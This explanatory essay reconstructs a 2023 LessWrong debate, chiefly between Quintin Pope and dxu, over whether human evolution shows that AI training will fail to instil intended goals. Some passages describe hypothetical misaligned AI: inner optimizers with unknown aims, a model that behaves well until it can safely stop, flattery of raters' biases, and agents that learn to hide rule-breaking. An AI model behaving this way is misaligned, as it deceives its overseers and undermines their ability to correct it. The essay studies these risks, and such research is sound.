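# dxu and Quintin Pope on evolution, gradient descent and AI goals: a 2023 LessWrong exchange

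## Background: Yudkowsky's argument and Pope's objections

In March 2023 the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a long critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and a commenter called dxu replied. They disagreed about whether human evolution is good evidence of how hard it will be to align AI, that is, to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He has long argued that AI training may fail to instil its intended goal, as natural selection failed to make humans want to spread their genes as widely as possible. Pope thinks this argument, called the evolution analogy, is nearly worthless as a guide to AI, and dxu defends it.

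Pope, who calls himself an alignment "insider", takes the danger seriously but put the chance of doom at around 5%, where Yudkowsky treats it as close to certain. Daniel Filan, the host of the alignment podcast AXRP (2023), introduced Pope as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory, an approach that looks for what AI training has in common with the way a person learns over a lifetime. Pope's main complaint is that Yudkowsky draws lessons about AI from human evolution rather than from this kind of learning. dxu, who posts under that handle, writes technical comments on subjects such as idealised theories of prediction and the limits of language models, and in this exchange takes up a line of argument associated with MIRI.

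### The evolution analogy

The exchange was prompted by Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an episode of a cryptocurrency podcast released on February 20. The hosts asked Yudkowsky why it should be hard to give an AI even basic morality. He answered that morality was beside the point, because nobody knows how to get a powerful AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world as a side effect. He cited natural selection as evidence.

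For millions of generations, Yudkowsky said, natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry. Yet people had no concept of it until scientists worked it out. Instead, they had a set of drives that happened to produce children in ancestral conditions. In modern conditions, people with the same drives have sex using condoms. If natural selection had been a competent engineer, he said, condoms would revolt us and men would fight for the right to donate to sperm banks.

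A tighter, written version is item 16 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) to kill everyone. It uses a few technical terms. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned and that change during training. A loss function measures the network's error. Gradient descent is the training method that repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces this error. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encountered in training and those it encounters later.

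Yudkowsky claims in item 16 that training hard on an exact loss function does not mean the AI will represent that function internally and keep pursuing it after a distribution shift. "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", he writes, and humans are the only case we know about. He also thinks there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. He argues that a search with limited resources stops at the first solutions that score well, and that those solutions do not aim at the score.

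Taken alone, this is a fairly modest claim. Yudkowsky says it is enough to sink proposals which assume that training on some simple concept yields an AI that cares about exactly that concept. It does not follow that the AI will care about something lethal, and other items on the list have to carry that part:

- In item 17 he adds that nobody has a general method for putting a chosen property inside a system, or for checking that it is there, because a loss function only sees outward behaviour.
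- In item 21 he argues for an asymmetry. A wrong belief produces wrong predictions, which training then corrects. A goal that agrees with the loss function on every test case and departs from it elsewhere produces no error, so nothing corrects it. Hence his conclusion that capabilities generalize further than alignment does.
- In item 15 he points to the timing. Humans went on reproducing much as before through most of their rise, and contraception arrived late, in one fast burst along with much other technology.

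These items all concern goal generalization, which is how the aims a system shows in training carry over to situations unlike its training. A related idea is the inner optimizer, a process inside a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its trainers intended. In the standard example, natural selection is the outer process and human planning is the inner one.

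### Pope's answer: selection never touched values directly

Pope replied on March 21, 2023, with *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which goes through the interview claim by claim. The post covers many topics, but he told Yudkowsky that evolution was the one he would most like an answer on. In an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (August 13, 2022), he had quoted item 16 and disputed it.

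In the earlier piece, Pope mainly argues that evolution could influence people's values only indirectly. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain that learns, along with its reward circuitry, the inborn mechanisms that determine which experiences reinforce behaviour. A person's values then form during life, through that learning and the person's surroundings. Pope argues that if you know someone's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, you can't learn anything more about what they will value from their evolutionary history. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts an AI's weights, which is where its values would have to be.

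He then argues that evolution in particular was bound to fail because no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness. Selection can only favour a trait that varies across a population, and people without the concept couldn't vary in how much they cared about it. In the 2023 post, Pope compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you control only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. By contrast, an AI that learns from human writing will presumably have a concept of human values before its training ends.

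This argument seems to separate two things that the analogy conflates, and it is probably the best argument in either post. It gives a specific cause of evolution's failure and a reason to think AI training lacks that cause. But it removes only one obstacle. An AI may have a concept of human values without caring about them, and Yudkowsky's complaint in item 17 is that nobody knows how to make a system care about a chosen thing. It is also unclear which concept of human values the AI would have. One reader of the 2022 post asked how an AI would come to value doing what is right when professional philosophers still dispute what that means.

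In 2022 Pope roughly estimated how much each kind of evidence should count. He gave about 60% of the weight to how individual humans come by their values, about 4% to evolution, and the remaining 36% to everything else, including economics, game theory and machine learning results. He later noted that he had shifted a good deal of weight towards machine learning. His reasons for weighting human learning above evolution are mostly practical. There are billions of people, each with a slightly different upbringing, and researchers can watch them learn today, whereas the human species evolved once, long ago, under pressures that nobody can now measure. A genome is also tiny next to a brain or a large network, and experience with machine learning suggests that size strongly affects how a system learns.

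Pope accepts a good part of item 16, since he does not think trained systems end up wanting whatever their training rewards. He writes that most people would not press a button that delivers maximal pleasure and kills a beloved relative, which means that humans are misaligned with their own reward circuitry. He goes further in the 2023 post and says that training a network on an objective almost never produces a desire to maximise that objective. GPT models predict text, but he sees no sign that they want to, any more than water wants to flow downhill. He disagrees about what the gap between training objective and resulting values looks like, because he thinks it is orderly. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without dogs, even if given enormous power.

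### Three levels of a learning process

After commenters disputed this part of the 2023 post, Pope added a long edit explaining why he thinks evolution and AI training differ so much. In it, he writes that every existing learning process, whether human, animal or artificial, has three levels.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up how learning works | Genome | Training code |
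| Middle | Stores what the learner has picked up | Connectome | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies the stored material to the situation at hand | Activations | Activations |

The training code specifies things like how many layers a network has, how to compute its loss and how to update its weights in response. Similarly, the genome specifies which regions a brain has, how they connect and what counts as rewarding. The connectome is the pattern of connections between the brain's neurons. Like a network's weights, it accumulates information and habits from experience. Activations are the momentary signals that pass through the network or the brain.

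Pope accepts that genes directly wire some human behaviour, such as the regulation of the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. He also accepts that the genome influences what a person comes to value, through the reward circuits. But in his view it does not set those values, and evolution hardly acts on the middle level. What one generation learns is lost when it dies, and its children have to relearn it from their surroundings, including their parents.

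Gradient descent works on the middle row of the table and natural selection works on the top row, so the two are mismatched. The closest thing in AI development to natural selection would be a search over training programs that uses each candidate program to train a new network from scratch and keeps the programs whose networks do well.

### The ice cream example

Yudkowsky had used ice cream in the interview to show how desires go astray. People evolved to want strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle, he said, and then along came a food that suited their taste buds better than anything in the environment that had shaped them. By the same logic, an AI that trains very hard at predicting humans might end up liking odd little things that count as "human" by its own lights and are much easier to predict. (He called this a very unreliable wild guess.)

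Pope retells the story step by step. Ancestors who happened to eat food high in sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children. Selection therefore favoured reward circuitry that made them look for more of that food, and humans ended up with circuits that fire when they eat it, in complicated ways that depend on appetite and mood. When a modern person eats ice cream, the circuits fire, and the person becomes a bit more inclined to get into situations that involve ice cream. After enough repetitions, the person has what people call a food preference. Meanwhile, sellers have found that people pay for food that reinforces its own consumption, so they make more of it.

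In this account, people who never lived in the ancestral environment come to like ice cream through ordinary reinforcement in the modern one. The liking does not result from already formed values going wrong in a new environment.

That is why Pope insists on two sets of training runs. In his account, one group of brains learned in an environment that rewarded eating gazelle and a different group learned in one that rewarded eating ice cream, so it is unsurprising that they like different foods. In the usual account, evolution trained a single system on gazelle, and the system's behaviour changed when it was later deployed in a world with ice cream. If that were right, it would be alarming, because an observer could have learned nothing about the system's behaviour in deployment by watching it in training.

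Pope argues that the human equivalent of an AI moving from training to deployment is something like a hunter who grows up eating gazelle and walks into a modern town as an adult. Comparing ancient and modern populations doesn't show what that person would do before tasting anything new. Pope adds that two systems trained on different data usually diverge more than one system does when it faces two kinds of input, so anyone who treats evolution as humanity's training will be too pessimistic about how stable an AI's behaviour is.

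If Pope is right about the two runs, the evolution analogy loses its best-known illustration, but that doesn't show that an AI's aims will carry over well. For that, he relies on separate evidence from individual human lives, such as the example of the dog lover.

The practical lesson Pope draws from ice cream is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". People form a preference for ice cream only after they eat it and their reward circuits fire, so developers who want to avoid a similar failure should make sure that training does not reinforce the behaviour they fear. Pope grants that this isn't easy, especially since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows. But he considers it a recognisable problem within reinforcement learning (training by reward), whereas Yudkowsky had suggested in the interview that the field might need a different methodology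 altogether.

The advice is less reassuring if the people giving rewards can't recognise a bad action. Yudkowsky had already argued, in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system which learns from their ratings learns the errors too. Item 16 raises a further difficulty about situations that never came up in training, where there was no action to reward or leave unrewarded.

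### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky commented briefly, calling the post "kinda long" and asking which objection Pope considered strongest. He also wondered why anyone would answer an off-the-cuff podcast for a lay audience, and suggested picking one item from Yudkowsky's written list. Pope replied that he had done that seven months earlier, with item 16, in a post that drew less than 5% of the comments the new one got in a day.

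Pope said his strongest objection was to a different passage, about whether current AIs improve themselves, but that he would be most interested in a response on evolution. Yudkowsky responded only to the objection about self-improvement. He said Pope had misunderstood him, and that he had meant that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him. He added a second edit to the post, arguing that the clarified claim is also wrong because developers can build systems that keep learning while they run, but mostly choose not to.

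The misunderstanding matters more to the evolution analogy than either of them said at the time. Yudkowsky was comparing a human lifetime to a single run of a finished model, whereas Pope compares a lifetime of learning to the model's training. In an earlier exchange that Pope quotes, Yudkowsky had described humans as 7.5 megabytes of evolved data that then learn from terabytes of experience, so he knew that evolution had produced a learner. He still compared evolution to gradient descent, while Pope still compared it to writing the training code. Pope argued his side further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* in April 2023, but in the comments under the March post, dxu argued for keeping the analogy.

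## dxu's defence of the evolution analogy, and Pope's replies

Pope's case depends on the premise that gradient descent works directly on an AI's values, whereas evolution could only influence human values indirectly. dxu rejects that premise. dxu's defence is scattered over several LessWrong discussions, mostly with people other than Pope. The site collects these comments on a page called *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*. In the thread under Pope's post, a commenter pressed him hardest on the two-level argument described below.

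### Whether training reaches the goals inside

dxu's clash over this premise was with a LessWrong user called simon, and it concerned large language models, systems like GPT-4 that predict text a fragment at a time. simon thinks of the role a model plays in a given conversation as a mask, and thinks that whatever goals the model has belong to the mask. dxu worries about what lies behind it. Take a model that correctly names the best move in a chess position. dxu argues that it can't do this without something like a search going on inside. If so, training on plain prediction can produce an inner optimizer, and nobody has yet said what that optimizer is after.

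simon's answer is that it is after whatever training reinforced. An inner process that merely wanted to be capable of answering questions would score no better than one that wanted to answer them, so a hidden goal would be extra machinery that earns nothing. dxu replied by denying that the training task has "any direct influence on the inner optimizer's cognition". Pope holds almost exactly the opposite, that gradient descent "directly optimizes over values / cognition".

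dxu and Pope seem to mean different things by "direct". Pope is right that gradient descent changes the weights themselves, including any that store a goal, with no lifetime of learning in between. But each change depends on the error in the model's output, and a wrong goal that fits all the training data produces no error, as Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin*. This is the strongest form of dxu's point, but it leaves out how easily gradient descent finds such a goal, which also matters. simon's remark about extra machinery amounts to a guess that such a goal is harder to find.

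simon later accepted part of dxu's picture: the network builds a temporary model of the situation, and the machinery that builds it is distinct from the mask. But simon didn't accept that this machinery has aims of its own. A datacentre full of chips can run one agent-like program today and a different one tomorrow, and nobody concludes that the datacentre has thoughts of its own. simon also reads the evolution analogy differently, matching evolution with training and human goals with the mask.

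### Evolution as a two-level process

In the thread under *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope's main reply to the analogy's defenders was that evolution is a "bi-level" process. It tunes reward circuitry and other inherited features, but nobody supervises the learning within each lifetime to correct a reward for the wrong behaviour or to supply new experiences when a bad habit appears.

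This is an objection to the premise that evolution and gradient descent are the same kind of trainer. AI developers can choose the training data and decide what to reward, and they can change both when they see a problem. Steven Byrnes, answering a LessWrong question titled *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, also thinks that evolution mostly produces an algorithm that learns within a lifetime.

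One commenter objected that developers will end up in evolution's position anyway. Once an AI leaves its curated training data and learns from new experiences in the world, its developers will have chosen its reward mechanism but not its individual rewards. Another commenter suggested preventing the system from updating in the field, logging the events it fails to predict, and retraining it in batches. That would preserve Pope's distinction, but only for developers who accept the restriction.

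The distinction is a bit blurred in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate some of a model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a reward model that scores many more. The reward model then works rather like reward circuitry. Still, developers can examine its scores and retrain it partway through training, whereas evolution could never revise an animal's reward circuitry during that animal's lifetime.

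Another objection came from a commenter who disagreed with Pope about where values are. The commenter argued that a person's core values lie in the parts of the brain that evaluate rewards, while the parts that learn mostly hold strategies for getting them. If so, evolution shaped values directly. Pope's example of the pleasure button counts against this, because most people would refuse to press it, so what they value isn't simply the firing of their reward circuits.

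A commenter also challenged Pope's claim that evolution has little effect on what a brain learns, pointing out that parents pass on skills and traditions as well as genes. Pope answered that he meant biological evolution, and that cultural evolution wouldn't have inclusive genetic fitness as its objective. The commenter replied that selection acts on genes and culture together, since children tend to get both from their parents. That may well be true, but it does little to support the analogy, because if selection favoured a mixture of genes and culture, it is less surprising that people don't care about spreading their genes in particular.

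### A lifetime as a prompt

The commenter who had prompted Pope's two-level reply then proposed a different way to line up the two cases. They compared a language model's long training to evolution, and its reading of a prompt (the text it receives in use) to a human lifetime. On this view, evolutionary history matters to a person only because it shapes how that person interprets new input, and training matters to a model in the same way. Developers don't direct what happens inside the model as it reads. They can only "run more generations", though often in environments they choose.

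This challenges Pope's assumption that gradient descent belongs with lifetime learning. It has some merit, since models do learn from prompts without changing their weights. Pope notes in a footnote that they can pick up a task from instructions, write a plan and then use it, and even learn to classify images. Unless developers later train on the conversation, the model loses this learning when the conversation ends, much as a generation's learning is lost in Pope's account of evolution.

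The proportions are badly off, though, because a person acquires nearly everything after evolution, the supposed training, while a model acquires nearly everything during training. Yudkowsky had counted a human's evolved information in megabytes and lifetime experience in terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, holds two terabytes, while a prompt of a million text fragments is roughly four megabytes.

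The commenter noticed this reversal and thought it probably makes alignment harder, because facts about the world get mixed up with rewards and with the design of the thinking process. But the reversal also helps Pope's argument about the missing concept. That argument holds even if a prompt is the right analogue of a lifetime, because a model's weights already contain some concept of human values before it starts on a prompt.

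Pope had also asked why anyone would study the failures of a process that was much stupider than people and had fewer tools. He added that evolution worked on two levels, made up for its limits with millions of generations, and wasn't an example of the distribution shift that worries people. dxu thought that most of this was true of language models as well. Parts of their training run at well below human intelligence, and gradient descent also makes tiny changes over many steps. Developers want answers and conversation, but they train models to predict text because that is easy to do at scale. dxu mostly conceded the point about tools.

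The remark about prediction is the best of these because developers have picked a convenient target instead of what they want, which is a recognisable version of the problem the analogy is supposed to illustrate.

Later changes in training have made the prompt comparison somewhat better. When developers began to reward models such as OpenAI's o1 for reaching correct answers through long written reasoning, dxu said this "basically obviates" safety arguments that relied on models imitating humans. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, thought that was too strong, because a model that starts from human-legible strategies may learn to combine them rather than replace them. Either way, gradient descent now tunes a system that reasons at length before it answers, which is a bit more like evolution tuning a learner.

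### How each process finds its next step

Gradient descent and natural selection are more similar than they look in how they find their next update. People who object to the analogy often say the two are different algorithms, but this confuses how a process finds an update with what the update changes.

Suppose that an organism has two adjustable traits, x and y, both starting at zero, and that its fitness nearby is 10 + 3x + y. The gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase, is three units of x for every unit of y. Now give it four offspring, each with one trait shifted up or down by 0.1. Changing x gives fitnesses of 10.3 and 9.7, and changing y gives 10.1 and 9.9. If each leaves descendants in proportion to its fitness, the averages in the next generation are:

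- x: 0.1 × (10.3 − 9.7) / 40 = 0.0015
- y: 0.1 × (10.1 − 9.9) / 40 = 0.0005

The population has moved three to one, exactly along the gradient, although no single offspring moved that way and nothing computed a slope.

The same holds for any number of parameters. Let F be the parent's fitness and g the gradient, and let each parameter mutate independently with mean zero and a small variance σ². An offspring with mutation m has a relative fitness of 1 + (g·m)/F. Multiply that by m and average over all possible mutations, and the result is σ²g/F. (Gradient descent goes down an error rather than up a fitness, but that only changes the sign.)

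This is only an average, and a real generation has a limited number of offspring. The effect of selection is the fitness-weighted average of the offspring minus their plain average. Some parameters that have little or no effect on fitness will correlate with it by chance, so the step will drift in their direction too. With n offspring and d parameters, this sideways noise is about √(d/n) times as large as the part of the step along the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the actual step and the gradient, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are at right angles, is therefore about √(n/(n+d)).

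For 10,000 offspring and a billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.003, so the step is almost at right angles to the gradient. It is still about 100 times better aligned than a random step, and if the slope stayed the same, the noise would average out over the generations. But reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 333 million offspring. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it calculates the slope for every weight at once, using a sample of the training data. Its steps are noisy too, but the noise comes from which examples are in the sample rather than from guessing at directions.

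Real reproduction is more complicated than this calculation. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Oly Sourbut with working out conditions under which selection and gradient descent are equivalent. The essay names recombination, the shuffling of two parents' genes, as the biggest difference. Luck also affects who survives, and on a curved fitness landscape a population can split into groups that evolve in different directions. A commenter under Pope's post argued that evolution can solve problems gradient descent can't, because it only has to avoid death and doesn't have to move in any particular direction.

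These are all differences in how well or how widely each process searches. They matter a lot for speed, but they are not by themselves a reason to think that one process instils its target as a goal and the other doesn't.

### What the step changes

The parameters in that calculation could stand for anything. Selection acts on what a network has learned if they are its weights, but on the instructions for building a learner if they are genes. Someone who could run gradient descent on the human genome, with exact gradients and no noise, would only be tuning things like reward circuitry, and every child would still have to learn its values from its own life. So the mathematical relation between the two algorithms does not answer Pope's objection.

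Researchers have tried versions of all the combinations:

| What changes | By mutation and selection | By gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What a system has learned | Evolving a network's weights | Ordinary AI training |
| How a system learns | Natural evolution; evolving network architectures | Training networks to learn faster |

Pope lists both evolved architectures and gradient descent over learning curves among methods that mostly don't work very well. He also says he wouldn't have strong expectations about whether a network trained by evolution or one trained by gradient descent would learn simpler functions. He could therefore accept the whole calculation above, but he objects to applying a result from the bottom row of the table to the top row.

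That objection defeats the version of the analogy in which ancient humans are a system in training and modern humans are the same system in deployment. It is weaker against dxu's claim about inner optimizers, because in both rows the process selects on results, and different aims can produce the same results.

### Whether something deeper connects the two

A defender of the analogy might accept all these differences of mechanism and say that they don't matter, because some general law about optimization covers both cases. dxu had defended this style of reasoning in earlier comments on a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. dxu's example was the conservation of energy, which follows from Noether's theorem, a result that ties conserved quantities to symmetries in the laws of physics. People who don't know the theorem can easily imagine a universe like ours without conservation.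 Once they understand it, they find that much harder. (dxu was often speaking for a mental model of Yudkowsky in that discussion, and said so.)

One reply was that readers shouldn't believe in a deep theory linking AI and evolution until someone sets out its compelling parts. Otherwise they would also have to believe in deep theories linking AI to capitalism or symbolic logic. This seems right, since Noether's theorem has a precise statement and a proof, and nobody in these exchanges offers anything comparable about goals.

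The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about these disputes, makes a more modest argument. He brings up human evolution because it is the only known example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence, and he doesn't think its differences from gradient descent affect the lessons he draws.

Pope answered this kind of argument in a reply to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He was writing about the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become much more general and their earlier alignment breaks down. His reasoning uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by

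P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | no hypothesis).

The hypothesis here is that some general feature of optimization causes such turns, and the evidence is the sudden rise of humans. If that rise was nearly certain given the general feature and nearly impossible without it, the likelihood ratio is enormous. Pope thinks that causes peculiar to evolution made the rise nearly certain either way, in which case the ratio is about 1 and the evidence makes the hypothesis no more or less likely.

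The same argument applies to values. If people were almost certain not to care about inclusive genetic fitness, for the reasons Pope gives, then their not caring is very weak evidence about training in general. Even if the chance of this outcome without any general cause were only 90%, someone who started at even odds that such a cause exists would move to about 53%.

Pope gives another example, the hypothesis that agents trained by reward simply do what they were trained to do. (He thinks this is false, but closer to the truth than most people on LessWrong believe.) The hypothesis is fairly reassuring when applied to AI training, but when applied to evolution it predicts that ancient and modern people will behave very differently, because their lives trained them on different things. For a similar reason, Pope rejects attempts to rescue the analogy by comparing evolution to programmers instead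 of gradient descent. He argues that what leads programmers to choose a training method is nothing like what led evolution to "choose" one.

Mowshowitz made the good point that if every human is a fresh system, what a system ends up wanting depends heavily on its inner learning process and the details of its data, and he didn't find that heartening. Pope agrees that a fresh copy trained on different data will behave differently, but he thinks this is too obvious to count as a lesson from evolution. His answer is less comforting if developers don't know which details of the data matter.

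Pope would rather draw lessons about AI from learning within a human lifetime, partly because brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction and less from reward. dxu disputed a similar argument from a user called jacob_cannell, who held that brains and language models learn very similar internal models because they have similar data and objectives. dxu objected that the same reasoning would apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power and the same data and objective, even though it would represent the world very differently from a person. jacob_cannell replied that such a predictor would end up recreating human brains. dxu agreed, but didn't think this made the predictor's own way of representing things human.

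dxu's example of an infinitely powerful predictor shows that similar data and a similar objective aren't enough by themselves to make two systems think alike. The example is extreme, and jacob_cannell went on to argue that real networks face limits that might push them towards brain-like solutions. dxu wanted people to look at the systems' internal representations before inferring that they think alike. jacob_cannell didn't claim that similar representations would make an AI safe, since humans share them and are often at odds with one another.

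## Whether trained goals carry over, and where the exchange ended

Even an AI that represents the world much as people do might pursue the wrong things in situations unlike those it was trained on. dxu expects this of capable systems, while Pope thinks trained behaviour is more stable. dxu argued the point with other LessWrong users and Pope argued it under his own post, so they weren't replying directly to each other.

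### Why dxu expects trouble outside training

In one discussion, someone suggested telling a powerful AI to optimize a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. dxu replied that the problem arises when the AI acts where no human is available to oversee it. What people would accept then becomes "purely counterfactual", and the AI has to supply the answer itself.

Another user, Ebenezer Dukakis, didn't see why a person's absence should matter. Engineers routinely test a model on examples it didn't train on, and they adjust and retrain it until it does well on those too. Dukakis also thought someone could always be present. dxu asked whether that meant a person would approve every ChatGPT output before it reached the user.

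They discussed an imaginary AI that describes the world in terms of quantum fields. To predict the next word of a philosopher's book, it might simulate the philosopher and read the words out of the simulation. Dukakis argued that this system would get plenty of practice at translating its description of the world into human terms. Dukakis understood dxu to be worried that the translation might work only for things that existed during training, and pointed out that the model would then do worse on new data, which would cost its developer money. That is a good answer for a system whose mistakes show up as bad predictions, but it helps less with a system that predicts people well and pursues something else, because its test scores would stay high.

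dxu also doubts that a mixture of drives survives intact as a mind becomes more coherent. People often settle an inner conflict by putting one interest below another, and dxu expects most of the drives that go into a mind's final values to fare badly this way, in humans and superintelligent AIs alike. On this view, Pope's dog lover would keep wanting dogs around only if that love came out on top. But human inner conflict is weak support for such a strong claim, since someone who puts family ahead of a career usually still wants the career.

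jacob_cannell, who had argued with dxu about whether language models think like people, offered human history as evidence on the other side. Brains enormously increased human fitness, so evolution succeeded at aligning them. dxu brought up people uploading their minds to computers, and accused jacob_cannell of defining such unfamiliar environments out of existence. jacob_cannell answered that dxu had swapped an argument from history for one from predictions. It was like seeing the sequence 0, 1, 3, 7, where the obvious next number is 15, and rejecting the pattern because you predict 31.

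This is a fair point about history. But AI developers need to know what will happen in cases beyond their examples, and more than one rule can fit those examples.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

A commenter on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* raised this problem. They thought Pope's story about reward circuitry blurred the difference between good ancestral food and food like ice cream. Two functions, f and g, that differed only in how they reacted to ice cream would have behaved identically in the ancestral environment. Even a designer who knows that g is right can convey this only through training examples, and may not realise which alternatives those examples must rule out.

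For example, suppose every food has a richness score, and no ancestral food scores above 10. Under rule f, a food's value is its richness, x. Under rule g, the value is also x up to 10, but above that it is 20 − x, because too much richness is bad for you.

| Food | Richness | Value under f | Value under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Honey | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ice cream | 18 | 18 | 2 |

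If the training data contains only ancestral foods, both rules have zero error, so gradient descent wouldn't move from one to the other. Adding a million more foods with scores below 10 wouldn't change this. The designer could distinguish the rules by adding a single food with a score of 12, which f values at 12 and g at 8, but would have to know to include foods that score above 10.

Which rule a network learns then depends on which is easier to find, and here that is probably f, which has no bend in it. Pope argued that earlier training can change what is easy. He cited *Learning Which Features Matter*, a study of the language model RoBERTa. With little general training on text, the model handled a limited set of task examples by memorizing them or using shortcuts, but with more it tended to learn rules that made linguistic sense. This addresses the two-rules problem, because the examples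 don't have to determine the rule by themselves. The commenter still thought that aligned AI was a narrow target which most combinations of loss function and training data would miss. The RoBERTa result doesn't settle that, since ordinary text is full of evidence about grammar but may contain much less about what a powerful AI should do in a new situation.

The same ambiguity arises with goals. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then reinforcing more intelligent machines when people are happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he doesn't think this objection refutes it. In his view, reward reinforces whatever thinking came before it, so the result depends on what the system was already thinking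 and which rewards it received. He is right that even if a bad rule fits the data as well as a good one, that doesn't show training will pick the bad one.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a similar point in a reply to dxu. He described three kinds of model that might earn about the same reward:

- a model that wants to help people but plays to their biases, because that gets better ratings
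- a model that wants something else and behaves well until it can safely stop
- a model with a mix of motives, which mostly repeats what has worked before without understanding why

Shah expected models to be mostly of the last kind until they were well past human level. He was confused about why people were almost certain that training on an imperfect measure would end with everyone dead.

### Ice cream and "literally anything else"

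Pope replied to the commenter that liking ice cream is ordinary reinforcement, not a case of two rules diverging. "In my frame, there isn't any 'test' environment at all", he wrote, because a human lifetime is all training. Anyone who looked at the record of that training would see that reward followed ice cream and correctly predict that the person likes it. Pope doesn't think it matters if evolution "intended" something else, because AI developers aren't in evolution's position.

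Another commenter suggested that a genuine misgeneralization at this level would be someone learning from ice cream to enjoy licking cold things, and then licking a metal pole in winter. Pope's account allows for this. He says reward makes a learner do "similar stuff in the future", but someone still has to work out what the learner will treat as similar.

Pope then divided the ways a system could acquire any behaviour into two. In the first, developers directly train the behaviour, by rewarding it or by giving the system demonstrations to imitate. The second is "literally anything else". His examples include an inner optimizer that behaves well until training is over, a system that combines harmless pieces of behaviour into a harmful whole, and a system that learns from a coincidence in its data and goes wrong when the coincidence ends. He puts ice cream in the first group. Most failures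 worth much thought, he says, involve an AI that seems to behave well in training and badly afterwards, which doesn't happen in the ice cream story.

This doesn't answer the objection about f and g, because a system that learns from a coincidence in its data has learned f when its designers wanted g. Pope's division puts that problem in the second group but doesn't establish how likely it is.

He didn't claim otherwise. When someone asked whether he was proposing to use the true reward function, he said he wasn't proposing anything, only arguing that the ice cream example doesn't illustrate a failure that matters for alignment. He added that AIs "may behave badly for other reasons, of course".

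The first group isn't safe either. The commenter who had raised f and g agreed that an agent doing what earns it reward is not an inner alignment problem, which is a mismatch between the reward and the goals the system acquires. To the commenter, though, it looked like an outer alignment problem, where the reward fails to express what the designers want. The commenter expected people to train systems directly to do unwanted things, either because they choose a simple training setup over a correct one or because they build general abilities without suppressing the dangerous ones.

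Pope's own account of ice cream supports this, because the reward circuitry was in place long before ice cream existed. Developers who let an AI keep learning after release can't label every later experience either. Another commenter noted that removing the reward for ice cream would only lead people to eat chocolate instead, so a designer would have to foresee what people would invent from a taste for berries, milk and honey. Developers can correct a reward once they notice a problem, but by then the system has already learned from the original reward.

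### Why Pope expects more stability

Pope is optimistic about the second group for other reasons. He accepts, as literally stated, Yudkowsky's claim that the first solutions a search finds won't aim at the training objective, but he doesn't think it matters much, because people aren't tied to the concepts they start with and want to improve them. He takes research on the internals of trained language models to suggest that they hold many versions of a concept, some cruder than others, and use whichever suits the task. An AI could therefore move from a crude idea of what is good to a better one. This seems possible, but the AI would have to want the better version, and training would have to produce that desire too.

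Pope also argued that a system needn't behave well in every conceivable situation. Extreme pain or starvation could make anyone act badly, but people try to stay out of such situations. He cared more about whether a system seeks or avoids inputs that break its values, and he thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 already showed a weak preference for avoiding them. One commenter replied that those models had nothing to gain by breaking their own rules, but that an agent with a lasting goal might. The commenter added that developers who patched each case of rule-breaking they caught would also be selecting for agents that hid it.

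Another commenter asked whether methods that stop a chatbot from offending people would stop a biology AI from accidentally killing patients. Someone who appears to be Pope replied that they would, provided that people also give feedback on the biological output. If people train only the AI's language, according to the reply, the result depends on how accurately its written plans describe its designs. Training on accurate plans will also constrain the designs, and an AI with inaccurate plans can't use written planning to make better designs. This argument doesn't cover an AI that plans accurately without writing the plan down.

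dxu is sceptical of safety that comes from imitating people. To the extent that imitation makes an AI safe, dxu doesn't expect the AI to gain powerful new abilities without some further step that goes beyond imitation. Pope's evidence from language models would then be weakest for the systems that worry dxu most.

### Where the exchange stopped

The discussion under Pope's post stopped without an agreed conclusion. It isn't clear which of the comments there, if any, are dxu's, so we can't tell how the disagreement between dxu and Pope ended. One commenter raised f and g and also wrote the point-by-point reply comparing evolution's shortcomings with those of language model training, but nothing identifies that commenter as dxu.

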